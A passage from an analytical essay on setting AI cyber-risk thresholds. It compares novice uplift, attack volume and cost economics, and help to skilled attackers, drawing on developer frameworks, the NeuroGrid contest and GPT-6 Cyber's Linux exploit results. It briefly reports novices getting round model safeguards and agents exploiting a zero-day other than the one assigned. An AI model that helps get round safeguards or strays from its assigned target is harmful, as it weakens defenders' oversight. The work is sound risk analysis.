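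These are different thresholds, and a model could reach them years apart. Suppose a professional succeeds at each of the seven stages of an attack 95% of the time, and a novice with AI succeeds 80% of the time. The novice looks nearly as good at any single stage, but if the stages are independent, the professional completes the whole attack 70% of the time and the novice only 21%.

Microsoft's framework rates a model Medium if it partly automates discrete tasks, such as identifying targets, for a low-skilled person. Microsoft can release such a model under its ordinary rules. The framework requires further review and safeguards once a model reaches High, meaning that it helps people create and conduct destructive attacks.

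There is a case for acting earlier. Irregular argues that steady progress on the hardest steps is enough to change the economics of an attack, even if the model can't handle the full chain and a person still directs the operation. This is convincing for attackers who can already do the rest, but less so for novices because, as CSIS notes, the remaining steps matter as much as the model's help. A novice with a perfect exploit can't attack anyone without knowing how to deliver it, unless she can buy the missing steps from other criminals.

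Matching a professional across varied targets is harder still, because a professional adapts to unfamiliar networks. A novice might complete a whole attack because the model is very good at attacking one popular product. But she would be stuck at a company that didn't use that product, and a thousand novices relying on the same flaw in it would all be stuck once the maker fixed it.

The argument from intent and skill requires novices to be able to complete whole attacks, but not to be as good as professionals. In the example above, the novices succeed less than a third as often as professionals, but if there were a hundred times as many novices, they would still break into far more companies. On this argument alone, a developer should act before novices reach parity. The reasons for choosing parity as the standard are mainly practical.

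### The advantages of a human standard

A company director can immediately understand what it means for a model to make beginners as good as the professionals she pays to test her network, while OpenAI's High threshold takes more explaining. Uplift thresholds are also often vague. Companies write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to decide for themselves how much that is. Using a professional's skill as the threshold gives developers a level to measure against.

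Professional skill also goes out of date more slowly as a standard than an AI benchmark does, because people's unassisted skill changes much less from year to year than AI models' skill does. When Microsoft first screens its models, it uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so it has to find new ones as models improve. Sperisen and colleagues think that capture-the-flag contests, a common test of hacking ability, may soon no longer distinguish between strong models.

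The tasks can still become too easy. If novices with AI and unassisted professionals both solve every challenge, they get the same score even if one group would do better in a real attack. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which defenders can detect the attacker and respond, though these cost much more to run.

A developer can also test the claim on people. The Frontier Model Forum includes controlled trials among its methods for assessing cyber capabilities. Such trials measure what happens when a person uses the model, which testing the model alone can only suggest. These trials can be more realistic for cyber than for biology. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) says the ideal biological experiment would have amateurs try to make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers have to substitute harmless tasks of similar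 difficulty. For cyberattacks, he suggests letting participants attack organisations that have agreed to it, as penetration testers do. He has experts from state programmes in mind, but supervised novices could attempt the same kind of attack.

Finally, the standard suits the safeguards that developers already use for the general public. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that the people likely to gain most from help with biological and similar weapons have few resources, and so are unlikely to steal the model. Cyber novices are in the same position. They use the products companies offer them, so refusals, filters and identity checks on those products can apply to them. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) reported that built-in safeguards appeared to make language models less useful to novices seeking high-level instruction in hacking, although even novices found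 ways around them.

Those safeguards have two problems. DFRLab noted that the script or email a hacker wants often looks much like one with an innocent purpose, so a filter strict enough to stop novices would also hinder people fixing their own software. Novices can also run open models on their own computers. Schneier considers such models as good as the leading commercial ones, so he expects guardrails to fail in the long term. If he is right, applying safeguards at the threshold gives defenders more time but can't permanently keep professional skill from novices.

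### The comparison with biological weapons

The case for a novice threshold is strongest in biology. Karnofsky proposes one that a model would cross if it could advise someone with a college education but no deep expertise as effectively as a human expert, and so give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, he writes, and even fewer would also want to. But Amodei writes that the motive "only has to materialize once". COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars in lost output, so a single successful attack could be a global disaster.

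Developers applied similar reasoning to cyberattacks. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included a level for amateurs in both cyber and biology, and the company gave much the same reason for both. The Frontier Model Forum also presents the cyber thresholds as parallel to those in other areas of risk.

Most cyberattacks, however, harm one organisation and leave it able to recover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $1 million each would add up to $1 billion, but no single attack would come close to qualifying as severe. The first successful biological attack may be catastrophic, whereas the total harm from many attacks usually matters more in cyber, and defenders can learn as it grows. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where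 early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection before the damage became too great.

Amodei and Karnofsky, who both make the biological argument, are cautious about extending it to cyber. Amodei says he concentrates on biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with attackers. Karnofsky proposes two cyber thresholds, neither of which is about novices. One is for a model that raises a moderately resourced state to the level of the top intelligence services, and the other is for a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable flaws. He also thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for cyber than for some of the other risks he considers.

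Supporters of a novice threshold can reply that some cyberattacks do spread like a disease. Millions of organisations run the same software, so an exploit that works on one may work on all of them. An attack on a power company or water supplier also harms everyone who depends on it. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 largely through two exploits, caused $10 billion in damage, ten times OpenAI's threshold for a single incident.

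The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline shows that attackers can disrupt critical infrastructure without a state's resources. A criminal gang's ransomware led the operator to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. A novice with professional skill might not need a state's resources either. NotPetya is a weaker example because Western governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, so it shows how much damage an elite attacker can do with shared software.

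Severe attacks by such people are still rare, so the biological reasoning applies to cyberattacks only if there are a great many attempts. Suppose that one in 1,000 professional-level attacks causes a disaster by hitting something much of a country depends on. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5% with 50 attacks and 86% with 2,000. If the new attackers were only half as likely as professionals to cause a disaster per attack, the chance with 2,000 attacks would still be 63%.

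## The case for thresholds on attack volume and cost

A disaster is more likely after 2,000 attacks than after 50, whoever launches them. The extra attacks could come from novices, but also from a professional criminal who directs a hundred AI agents. A test that compares novices with professionals might miss the second source entirely. Alternative thresholds based on attack volume or cost per attack could account for it.

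Attack volume usually rises when the cost per attack falls, but either can change without the other. A gang may be unable to find another skilled member at any price. If AI agents can do that person's work and each attack still costs $5,000, the gang can attack far more companies. Another gang may be able to launder only three ransoms a month. Cheaper attacks would raise its profits but give it little reason to launch more.

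### More attacks from the same people

Suppose a professional working alone attempts five break-ins a month and succeeds in one. She then directs 100 agents, each of which also attempts five a month but succeeds only one time in ten, half her success rate. Together the agents make 500 attempts a month and break into 50 companies, even though no novice has improved.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers, because criminals already tolerate repeated failure and, when each attempt is cheap, a few successes pay for the rest. They assume a technically sophisticated attacker who wants money and is short of labour. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, assume a similar attacker, a capable criminal group with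 limited money and time, so neither argument depends on AI helping novices.

The less supervision agents need, the more of them one person can run. Someone can run ten agents if each needs one minute of attention in every ten, and a hundred if each needs one minute in every hundred. OpenAI similarly warned in December 2025 that models able to work alone for longer were making brute-force attacks possible. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

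An agent that needs very little attention may also need very little expertise from its operator. Novices would then benefit too, and a threshold based on expert-equivalence might trigger at about the same time as one based on volume. The volume threshold would trigger earlier if agents still needed an expert now and then, perhaps to get past an unusual defence or to judge whether a result is real. A professional could solve these problems and move on to the next agent, while a novice would get stuck, so attack volume would rise well before novices became dangerous.

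### Defenders with fixed capacity

Extra attacks can also do more than proportional harm, because the number of people who respond to them changes slowly. Suppose a team can handle ten incidents a month. In the simplest queueing model, incidents arrive at random, the team handles them one at a time, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. The average time from an incident's arrival to its resolution is then one month divided by the number of additional incidents the team could handle each month.

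| New incidents a month | Average time until resolved | Incidents open at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 1 |
| 8 | 15 days | 4 |
| 9 | 30 days | 9 |
| 9.5 | 60 days | 19 |

If incidents rise from 8 a month to 9.5, that is a 19% increase. But if intruders stay until the team gets to them, each intruder stays four times as long, and almost five times as many are inside at once. At ten or more incidents a month, the backlog grows without limit. Real teams do better than this because they take the worst cases first and call in outside help. In a large wave of attacks, though, many victims will be calling the same firms.

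Software maintainers are even scarcer, since everyone who uses a program depends on the same few people to fix it. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it had sent 304 critical findings with proposed patches to the maintainers of Linux, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026). Even help like this creates work, because somebody has to check each patch and every organisation that runs the software then has to install it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the security problems that have persisted for decades.

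Defenders can also use AI, so their capacity won't stay fixed. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public exercise in investigating attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for $28.80 in model and lookup fees. However, the models may have seen some answers in training, and the price leaves out the time analysts need to review the answers, which busy teams lack. Extra spending also helped attack more than defense for one cheap model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. Raising its limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge lifted its success in hacking puzzles from 76.1% to 86.4%, while raising its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question in the defensive exercise moved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

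The argument from capacity is therefore strongest for a sudden jump in attacks, before defenders have had time to hire or automate. It also applies only to attacks that differ from one another. Lohn (2026) notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that copies of a worm usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because a defence that stops one stops the rest. A million identical emails may take less effort to defend against than fifty separate break-ins, so a volume threshold would have to count distinct attacks.

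### What counts as a bottleneck

OpenAI's High threshold is the closest thing to a volume threshold in any of the developers' texts. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The threshold sets no amount of scaling, and it depends on a word that can give odd results.

A hypothetical gang can find 100 suitable targets a month, break into 5, control 50 networks and launder 8 ransoms. Breaking in is the bottleneck, so the gang completes 5 attacks a month. One AI model raises the gang's capacity for break-ins to 500 a month. That removes the bottleneck, but completed attacks rise only to 8 because laundering then limits them. A second model doubles the gang's original capacity at every stage. Breaking in is still the bottleneck, but the gang completes 10 attacks a month. A literal reading of the threshold covers the first model but not the second, even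 though the second adds more attacks.

The word "existing" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI attaches no date to it. Once a competitor's model has automated break-ins, the shortage of people who can do them may no longer exist, in which case the next model with the same ability would not remove an existing shortage. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this reading, but a fixed starting date would rule it out.

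A numerical threshold would help more. For example, a model could reach the threshold if it lets a team of ten professionals complete ten times as many different attacks a month as they could in 2024. The developer would still have to decide whether to include the stages that take place away from the computer, such as laundering the proceeds.

### Estimating volume before release

Nobody can count the attacks made with an unreleased model. If a developer waited for real attacks to increase, its safeguards would come after the harm had begun, and it might not know whose model was responsible. Victims often report attacks late and seldom know what tools the attacker used.

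The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is fairly relaxed about large-scale misuse, because its author expects people to notice small-scale misuse first, and a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. This is reasonable if misuse of a hosted model grows slowly. It doesn't work for open models, which nobody can withdraw. It is also weak against the rapid growth that concerns supporters of a volume threshold, since a criminal whose agents have broken into one company can point them at a thousand others the same week.

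A better answer is to test the model. A developer could give professionals a week and a large set of simulated networks, and count how many complete attacks they manage with and without the model. Rodriguez and colleagues already list the ability to repeat a task across many targets as worth measuring. The test would show how many attacks people could launch, but to predict how many they would choose to launch, the developer also needs to know which attacks are worth the money.

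### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money should attack when *p* × *V* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the target is worth to the attacker and *c* is the cost of trying. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, derives the same rule by averaging the gain over all attacks, including failures. His costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. He argues that cost is the main limit on how much attackers do, since they would attack every target all the time if attacks cost nothing.

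If one attempt in twenty succeeds and each attempt costs $5,000, an attacker profits on average only from targets worth more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500, the break-even value falls to $10,000.

The number of targets this adds depends on how value is spread across organisations. The table assumes a million organisations whose values to an extortionist follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000. The number worth more than *V* is then proportional to 1/*V*^α, so a larger α makes valuable targets rarer.

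| α | Worth over $100,000 | Worth over $10,000 | Targets added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 316,000 | 216,000 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 30,600 | 32 times |

With α at 1, the 90,000 added targets are worth about $26,000 each on average. Attacking each of them once would cost criminals $45 million, succeed 4,500 times and bring in about $115 million. Other distributions give very different results. For example, if every organisation were worth either $1 million or $2,000, the same fall in cost would add no targets.

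The rule also determines what share of attacks defenders have to block. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same condition, with *p* as the chance that the defender fails to block the attack. A company worth $100,000 to an attacker can make a $5,000 attack unprofitable by blocking 95% of attempts, but it has to block 99.5% if the attack costs $500. When the attacker's cost falls tenfold, the defender can let through only a tenth as many attempts.

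Attackers pay some costs only once, before the first attack. To account for these, Carlini and colleagues calculate total profit by multiplying the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtracting the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. If an exploit costs $200,000 and earns $5 per victim, the attacker needs more than 40,000 victims to make a profit. At $2,000, the attacker needs just more than 400, so programs with a few hundred users become worth attacking.

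Some evidence suggests that these upfront costs have protected people. Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers would be slow to exploit new flaws, would prefer easy ones and would usually exploit just one per version of a program. Data on two million attack signatures matched these predictions. Defenders who rely on that delay would have less time if AI cut these costs.

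### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio developed this economic approach to explain why most internet users avoid harm even though many neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attack would earn.

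Their theory depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of sending ten million phishing emails instead of five million. In a targeted attack, each victim takes separate work, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost.

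*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares mass and targeted attacks using a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach 386 people for the same money. In one experiment, personal messages fooled 72% of recipients, against 16% for generic ones, but that 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth far more than average, and these are rare when value is concentrated. The paper gives the example of wealth in the United States, where fewer than 2% of people have more than the average.

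AI doesn't make tailored attacks scalable in Herley's strict sense, because each extra victim still uses extra computing. It does make the work on each victim much cheaper, though perhaps not cheap enough for every kind of attack. Herley calculated that personalising the messages in that spam campaign would pay only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues used language models to search about half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or roughly $0.00012 to $0.0002 per email. The spammer would lose money at that price, but it is trivial for an extortionist who hopes to make thousands of dollars from one victim. The models found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional tool that cost $1.50. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth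 more than 40 cents.

Finding the right victims is another cost, and Herley thinks it is easy to underestimate. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. Signs that strong are very hard to find. A positive mammogram, for comparison, is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that as suitable victims become rarer, the share of them that criminals can attack at a profit falls sharply. A lower cost per attack makes it easier to select targets well enough to profit. If attempts became ten times cheaper, the criminal would need only one success in 200, and the sign would need to be only 50 times as common. He would also attack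 many more unprofitable targets, and their defenders would still have to respond.

The theory also gives reasons for caution about the 90,000 extra targets. Herley stresses that getting into an account is not the same as getting money out of it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to pass the cash on, and each mule can handle only one or two transfers. A thief with ten times as many passwords and the same number of mules earns about the same. Mass attacks also lower the price of stolen data by flooding the market. Ransoms may hold up better, since each victim is buying back its own data.

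### Google DeepMind's cost method

The break-even rule needs an estimate of how much a model changes *c*. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to get one. They consider falling costs the main risk from AI in cyberattacks, and they want to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

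The first step is to fill the basket. The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's security business Mandiant and other sources. They chose seven kinds of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- interception of traffic between two parties
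- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page

The second step is to map each kind of attack onto the attack chain and look for the expensive stages. The researchers did this using Mandiant's reconstructions of real attacks and the expert estimates for thirteen famous cases. The experts gave ranges, said how confident they were, and estimated the least a sophisticated attacker might need to spend.

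Next, the evaluators choose tests that target those stages. They are supposed to compare the model's speed with a person's, record how often it succeeds, check whether it can repeat the work on other targets, and judge how much knowledge its user still needs. By including that last judgment, a cost method can take some account of novices, although the researchers suggest only rough signs of the knowledge needed, such as how complicated the user's instructions have to be.

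Finally, the evaluators run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could cut the cost of attacks.

The researchers tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, giving it 50 unpublished challenges and up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It passed 40% of the tests on evasion and concealment, 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. It often made simple errors in its commands or kept trying variations on a generic approach. The researchers concluded that models at that time mostly helped attackers work faster and do more, rather than giving them breakthrough abilities.

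These results are old. By July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues had found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking challenges. The earlier results come from a different set, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

A plain average of test scores could mislead because it ignores how much each stage of an attack costs. Gemini did best at evasion, which the researchers consider most useful for keeping and controlling a foothold. They estimate that those two stages make up less than a tenth of the cost of an average attack in their sample. Gemini did worst at exploiting flaws, which matters most for getting in, an expensive part of an attack.

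The weak point is the last step, converting test scores into money. The published results give success rates and a heat map of potential savings, but no dollar total. A 30% success rate alone doesn't determine the cost of an attack. At $2 per attempt, working malware costs less than $7 on average if the attacker can check the results privately, but the same model may save nothing if each failure alerts the victim.

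### Wages and failed attempts

Cost estimates also depend on how much the evaluator assumes the attacker earns. Rodriguez and colleagues assumed a salary of $500,000 a year and put the average cost of preparing the exploit and malware at $206,700. If that is all labour, a criminal who earns $50,000 a year could do the same work for $20,670. If a model could do it for $5,000 in computing, the cost would fall 41-fold on the first salary but only about fourfold on the second. Google DeepMind's former threshold of a tenfold cut in cost applied to whole attacks, but a model could cross or miss a threshold of that kind because of an assumption about pay.

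Failures cause similar confusion. Kassianik and colleagues report costs per solved challenge of $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $3.18 for Claude Opus 4.8. They divide total spending by the number of challenges solved, so the figures include the cost of failed attempts. But the lowest figure in their table, $0.42, belongs to GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved only 9.4% of the challenges. Its figure is low because refusing costs almost nothing. A tester who looked only at cost per solved challenge would pick the model least useful to an attacker.

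The costs per solved challenge may be overstated, because the total spending appears to cover three attempts at each challenge, while the number solved is an average over the three. One success with GPT-5.5 may therefore have cost closer to 39 cents than $1.16. All these figures include only the model's fees, and a practice puzzle has no defender who notices a failed attempt and fixes the vulnerability.

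A developer can deal with much of this by fixing the wage, the tasks and the treatment of failures in advance, and using the same rules for every model. The dollar figures would still be artificial, but a fall from one model to the next would be informative, as a fall in a consumer price index is. The developer would also have to test the model without its safeguards, because otherwise the result would partly measure how often it refuses.

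### Attackers who do not need a profit

The break-even rule assumes that attackers want money. Herley treats financial crime as a separate category for this reason, and Carlini and colleagues leave out states, which they thought in 2025 already had all the resources they needed. A state that wants to disable an enemy's power grid won't be put off by a cost of $5 million, so cutting that to $500,000 may not change its plans.

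*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this point to attacks on the systems that many AI agents in finance share. Costs push ordinary criminals towards easier targets, but a state preparing to disrupt an economy is almost indifferent to them. Higher costs therefore reduce the number of moderately severe attacks but not the worst ones. By the same reasoning, a fall in cost would be a poor indicator of the chance of the very worst attack.

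States have limited budgets and a limited supply of skilled staff, so cheaper operations could still let them run more. That matters for espionage, where they pursue many targets at once. The objection is serious for a developer that cares mainly about rare disasters, but it doesn't support the expert-equivalence threshold, since a state's hackers aren't novices either.

### Cheap attacks and cheap defences

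Lohn makes the most direct challenge to the claim that more attacks mean more harm. He considers a target with several independent layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and detection systems, where an attack succeeds only by getting through all of them. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *f*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − *f*^*n*)^*N*

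Each extra layer of defense multiplies the number of attacks a target can withstand. In Lohn's example, ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach to one in 1,000 across about five attacks. By his formula, adding 17 more layers would keep the same odds across five million attacks.

The same reasoning applies to cheaper attacks. In the earlier example, where 5% of attempts succeeded, three extra layers of this quality would reduce the success rate to 0.4%. An attack costing $500 would then be profitable only against targets worth more than about $126,000, which would leave the defender slightly better off than before AI cut the cost.

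Lohn's result also holds when attackers learn from their mistakes, provided that defenders can catch them. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is under 5%, and doubling the number of layers makes it tiny.

But the layers have to be independent. If one administrator's password switches off both the firewall and the monitoring, they count as one layer. Lohn notes that an exposed web service may have few defences and that each addition can slow down the people who use the system. His model also assumes many attacks on one well-protected target, whereas cheaper attacks mostly bring in new targets. A single attack has an 8% chance of breaching a small firm with three of these weak layers, and the chance that at least one of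 ten attacks succeeds is 56%. If breaching the firm is worth $10,000 to a criminal, a fourth layer would make a $500 attack unprofitable. But tens of thousands of such firms would have to add that layer, and many have never had a reason to expect a tailored attack.

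## The case for a threshold on help to skilled attackers

Power companies, banks and ministries usually have more layers of defence than a small firm, and the attackers who breach them tend to be highly skilled. The United States government has attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and SolarWinds and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid to Russian state agencies. A developer that worries mainly about attacks like these might base its threshold on how much a model helps the teams that already carry them out.

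The record of past attacks is weaker evidence for this threshold than it looks. If grave attacks have so far required expertise, experts will have carried out all of them, whatever novices might do with better tools. Supporters therefore also need a reason to think AI will be especially useful to experts.

Proponents of this threshold argue that an expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and can finish a step that the model can't. Even a modest gain at each stage can then greatly improve an expert's chance of completing an attack. Suppose AI raises an elite team's chance of success at each of seven independent stages from 80% to 90%, and a novice's from 30% to 60%. The novice gains three times as many percentage points at each stage, but the team's chance of completing the attack rises from 21% to 48%, while the novice's rises from 0.02% to about 3%. The resulting harm also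 depends on the number of attackers in each group and their choice of targets.

An expert-equivalence test would miss the team's gain because it measures professionals only without AI, as a baseline. Suppose novices complete 10 of 100 tasks without AI and professionals complete 50. One model raises novices to 50 and professionals to 52. Another raises novices to 20 and professionals to 90. Only the first model crosses the threshold, though a gang of professional criminals would much prefer the second. A developer could fix this at fairly low cost by asking the professionals it has already recruited to do a second round of tasks with the model.

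OpenAI's Critical threshold would cover some models that greatly help skilled attackers, but OpenAI defines it by what a model can do without human intervention or when given only a general goal. A model that gets stuck once a day and needs an expert to correct it might fall short of Critical and still transform an elite team's work.

### Four kinds of help and how to test them

A model can help skilled people by speeding up their work, letting them work at a larger scale, giving them abilities they lacked, or producing results that no human team could reach. These need different tests, but tests of the first three can all compare each participant's performance with and without the model, using different tasks of similar difficulty. Half the participants start with the model and half without it, and the tasks that one half does with the model are the ones the other half does without it. This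 keeps practice or an easier set of tasks from favouring one condition.

This design suits experts because they are scarce and differ greatly from one another. Suppose the spread in skill between people is three times the variation in one person's results from task to task. If each person does one task per condition, a study with separate groups would need about 20 times as many participants for the same precision. But someone who learns a trick from the model in the first round may use it in the second round without it, which would make the model look less useful.

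Speed is the easiest to test, by timing professionals on tasks they can complete with or without the model. The testers also have to account for failures. If the model makes a ten-hour task possible for the first time, an average over completed tasks alone would make its user look slower.

To measure whether coverage has widened, testers could plant 100 flaws in a large collection of programs and count how many each team finds in a week. A team that only finds the same ten flaws sooner has become faster without widening its coverage.

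Testing for new abilities requires targets outside each participant's specialism. A gang that breaks into Windows networks may not know how to attack the equipment in a power station. Testers would first give the participants plenty of time without the model, to confirm that they are stuck and not just slow. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found two zero-days in a mock power plant run by the industrial security company Dragos. Both were in software that manages data for protective relays, which trip circuit breakers when something goes wrong. Dragos gave the model almost no information, which suggests that a gang without industrial experience could benefit. The exercise didn't test this, because Dragos is expert in these systems.

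When an AI does something no human team can do, testers have no human control group to compare it with, so they have to rely on outside experts and historical records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes one attempt, in which OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of 166 exploits that the company's agents had written for Linux and found ten techniques they had never seen. Outside specialists in attacking the Linux kernel didn't know them either. The techniques are therefore probably new to public research, but a state's hackers could have used one for years without telling anyone.

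Secrecy also makes it hard to find participants. Current members of a state's hacking team won't volunteer for a study, so testers would need stand-ins, such as former government specialists or winners of exploit-writing contests.

### The NeuroGrid contest

In November 2025 Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Among the 87 AI teams and 441 human-only teams that solved at least one, the AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%.

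The agents sped up experienced teams more than weak ones, but the advantage in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the ranking. Press reports that the agents helped experienced teams more are therefore true only of speed.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate as a multiple of human-only teams' | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

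The speed figures cover only teams that solved the relevant challenge. In a blog post with the same title as the briefing, Hack The Box adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. This fits the claim that using AI well takes skill.

The falling multiple doesn't show that strong teams gained less, since a team that already solves 60% of the challenges cannot triple its score. A rise from 5% to 16% multiplies the solve rate by 3.2 but adds only 11 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 84.5% multiplies it by 1.69 and adds 34.5 points.

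A more serious problem is that teams chose for themselves whether to use agents. A team that takes the trouble to connect agents to the contest may be more committed than one that signs up on a whim, and more than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none. The "top 5%" were also ranked by their results in the contest, which their agents may have improved, so they may not have been the most skilled teams beforehand. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, it compared about 6 AI teams with 48 human-only teams, and a few unusually good AI teams could account for the whole speed advantage.

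Hack The Box recommends that companies train their staff to work with AI, and it sells that training. But it also reports results that are less flattering to AI. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32, and no AI team solved three of them. Still, the contest can't show whether AI helps strong teams more than weak ones. To find out, Hack The Box would have to measure the teams' skill in advance and give every team AI agents for half of the challenges.

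### What GPT-6 Cyber adds to expert work

GPT-6 Cyber is a more recent example of AI help for people who are already skilled. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-6 Astra to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. Vetted customers get it through Daybreak Red, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes as access to specialised models for authorised security testing.

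OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports the Linux results, which came from one run in October 2026. Agents first picked the 7% of the kernel's code that mattered most for security and ordinary users could reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours, and a third group reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. The agents then wrote working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. The run cost about $1.2 million in model fees, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. Comparable exploits have earned $20,000 to $70,000 at exploit contests, although those prizes include the winner's profit.

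With the same system, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws, and coverage rose more than fivefold with the newer model. OpenAI's researchers used both models in the same way, which comes close to using skilled people as their own controls. But because the baseline is an earlier model, the comparison doesn't show how much the researchers gained over working without AI.

Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays for exploits against a hardened version of Linux, gives a rough human baseline. OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits against an adapted version of this target in 112 hours, for $32,936. Google had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of the same type from all entrants in 2026. But Google had not reviewed OpenAI's 21, and the other entrants may have used AI too.

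OpenAI's experts also had to check the agents' claims. In an early run the agents reported 200 successful exploits, and reviewers found that 20 of them had taken control through a different zero-day from the one assigned. That is an error for someone trying to fix a particular flaw, but an attacker could use either one. A program can also check whether an exploit gives control of a test machine, so an expert's ability to tell good output from bad may matter less here than the argument for this threshold assumes. That ability should matter more on a victim's live network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

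The Linux exploits also cover only part of an attack. They turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine, so the attacker has to get that account first. An expert using GPT-6 Cyber would still have plenty to do. The model succeeded 48.5% of the time on ExploitGym, a test of attacking a remote target through a specified flaw, up from 32.1% for its predecessor. On a test of finding flaws in websites, it found 40.3% of them, against 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

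Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that Astra, the base model, could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If GPT-6 Cyber is also weak at evading detection, an operator who knows how to stay hidden would get much more from it than one who doesn't.

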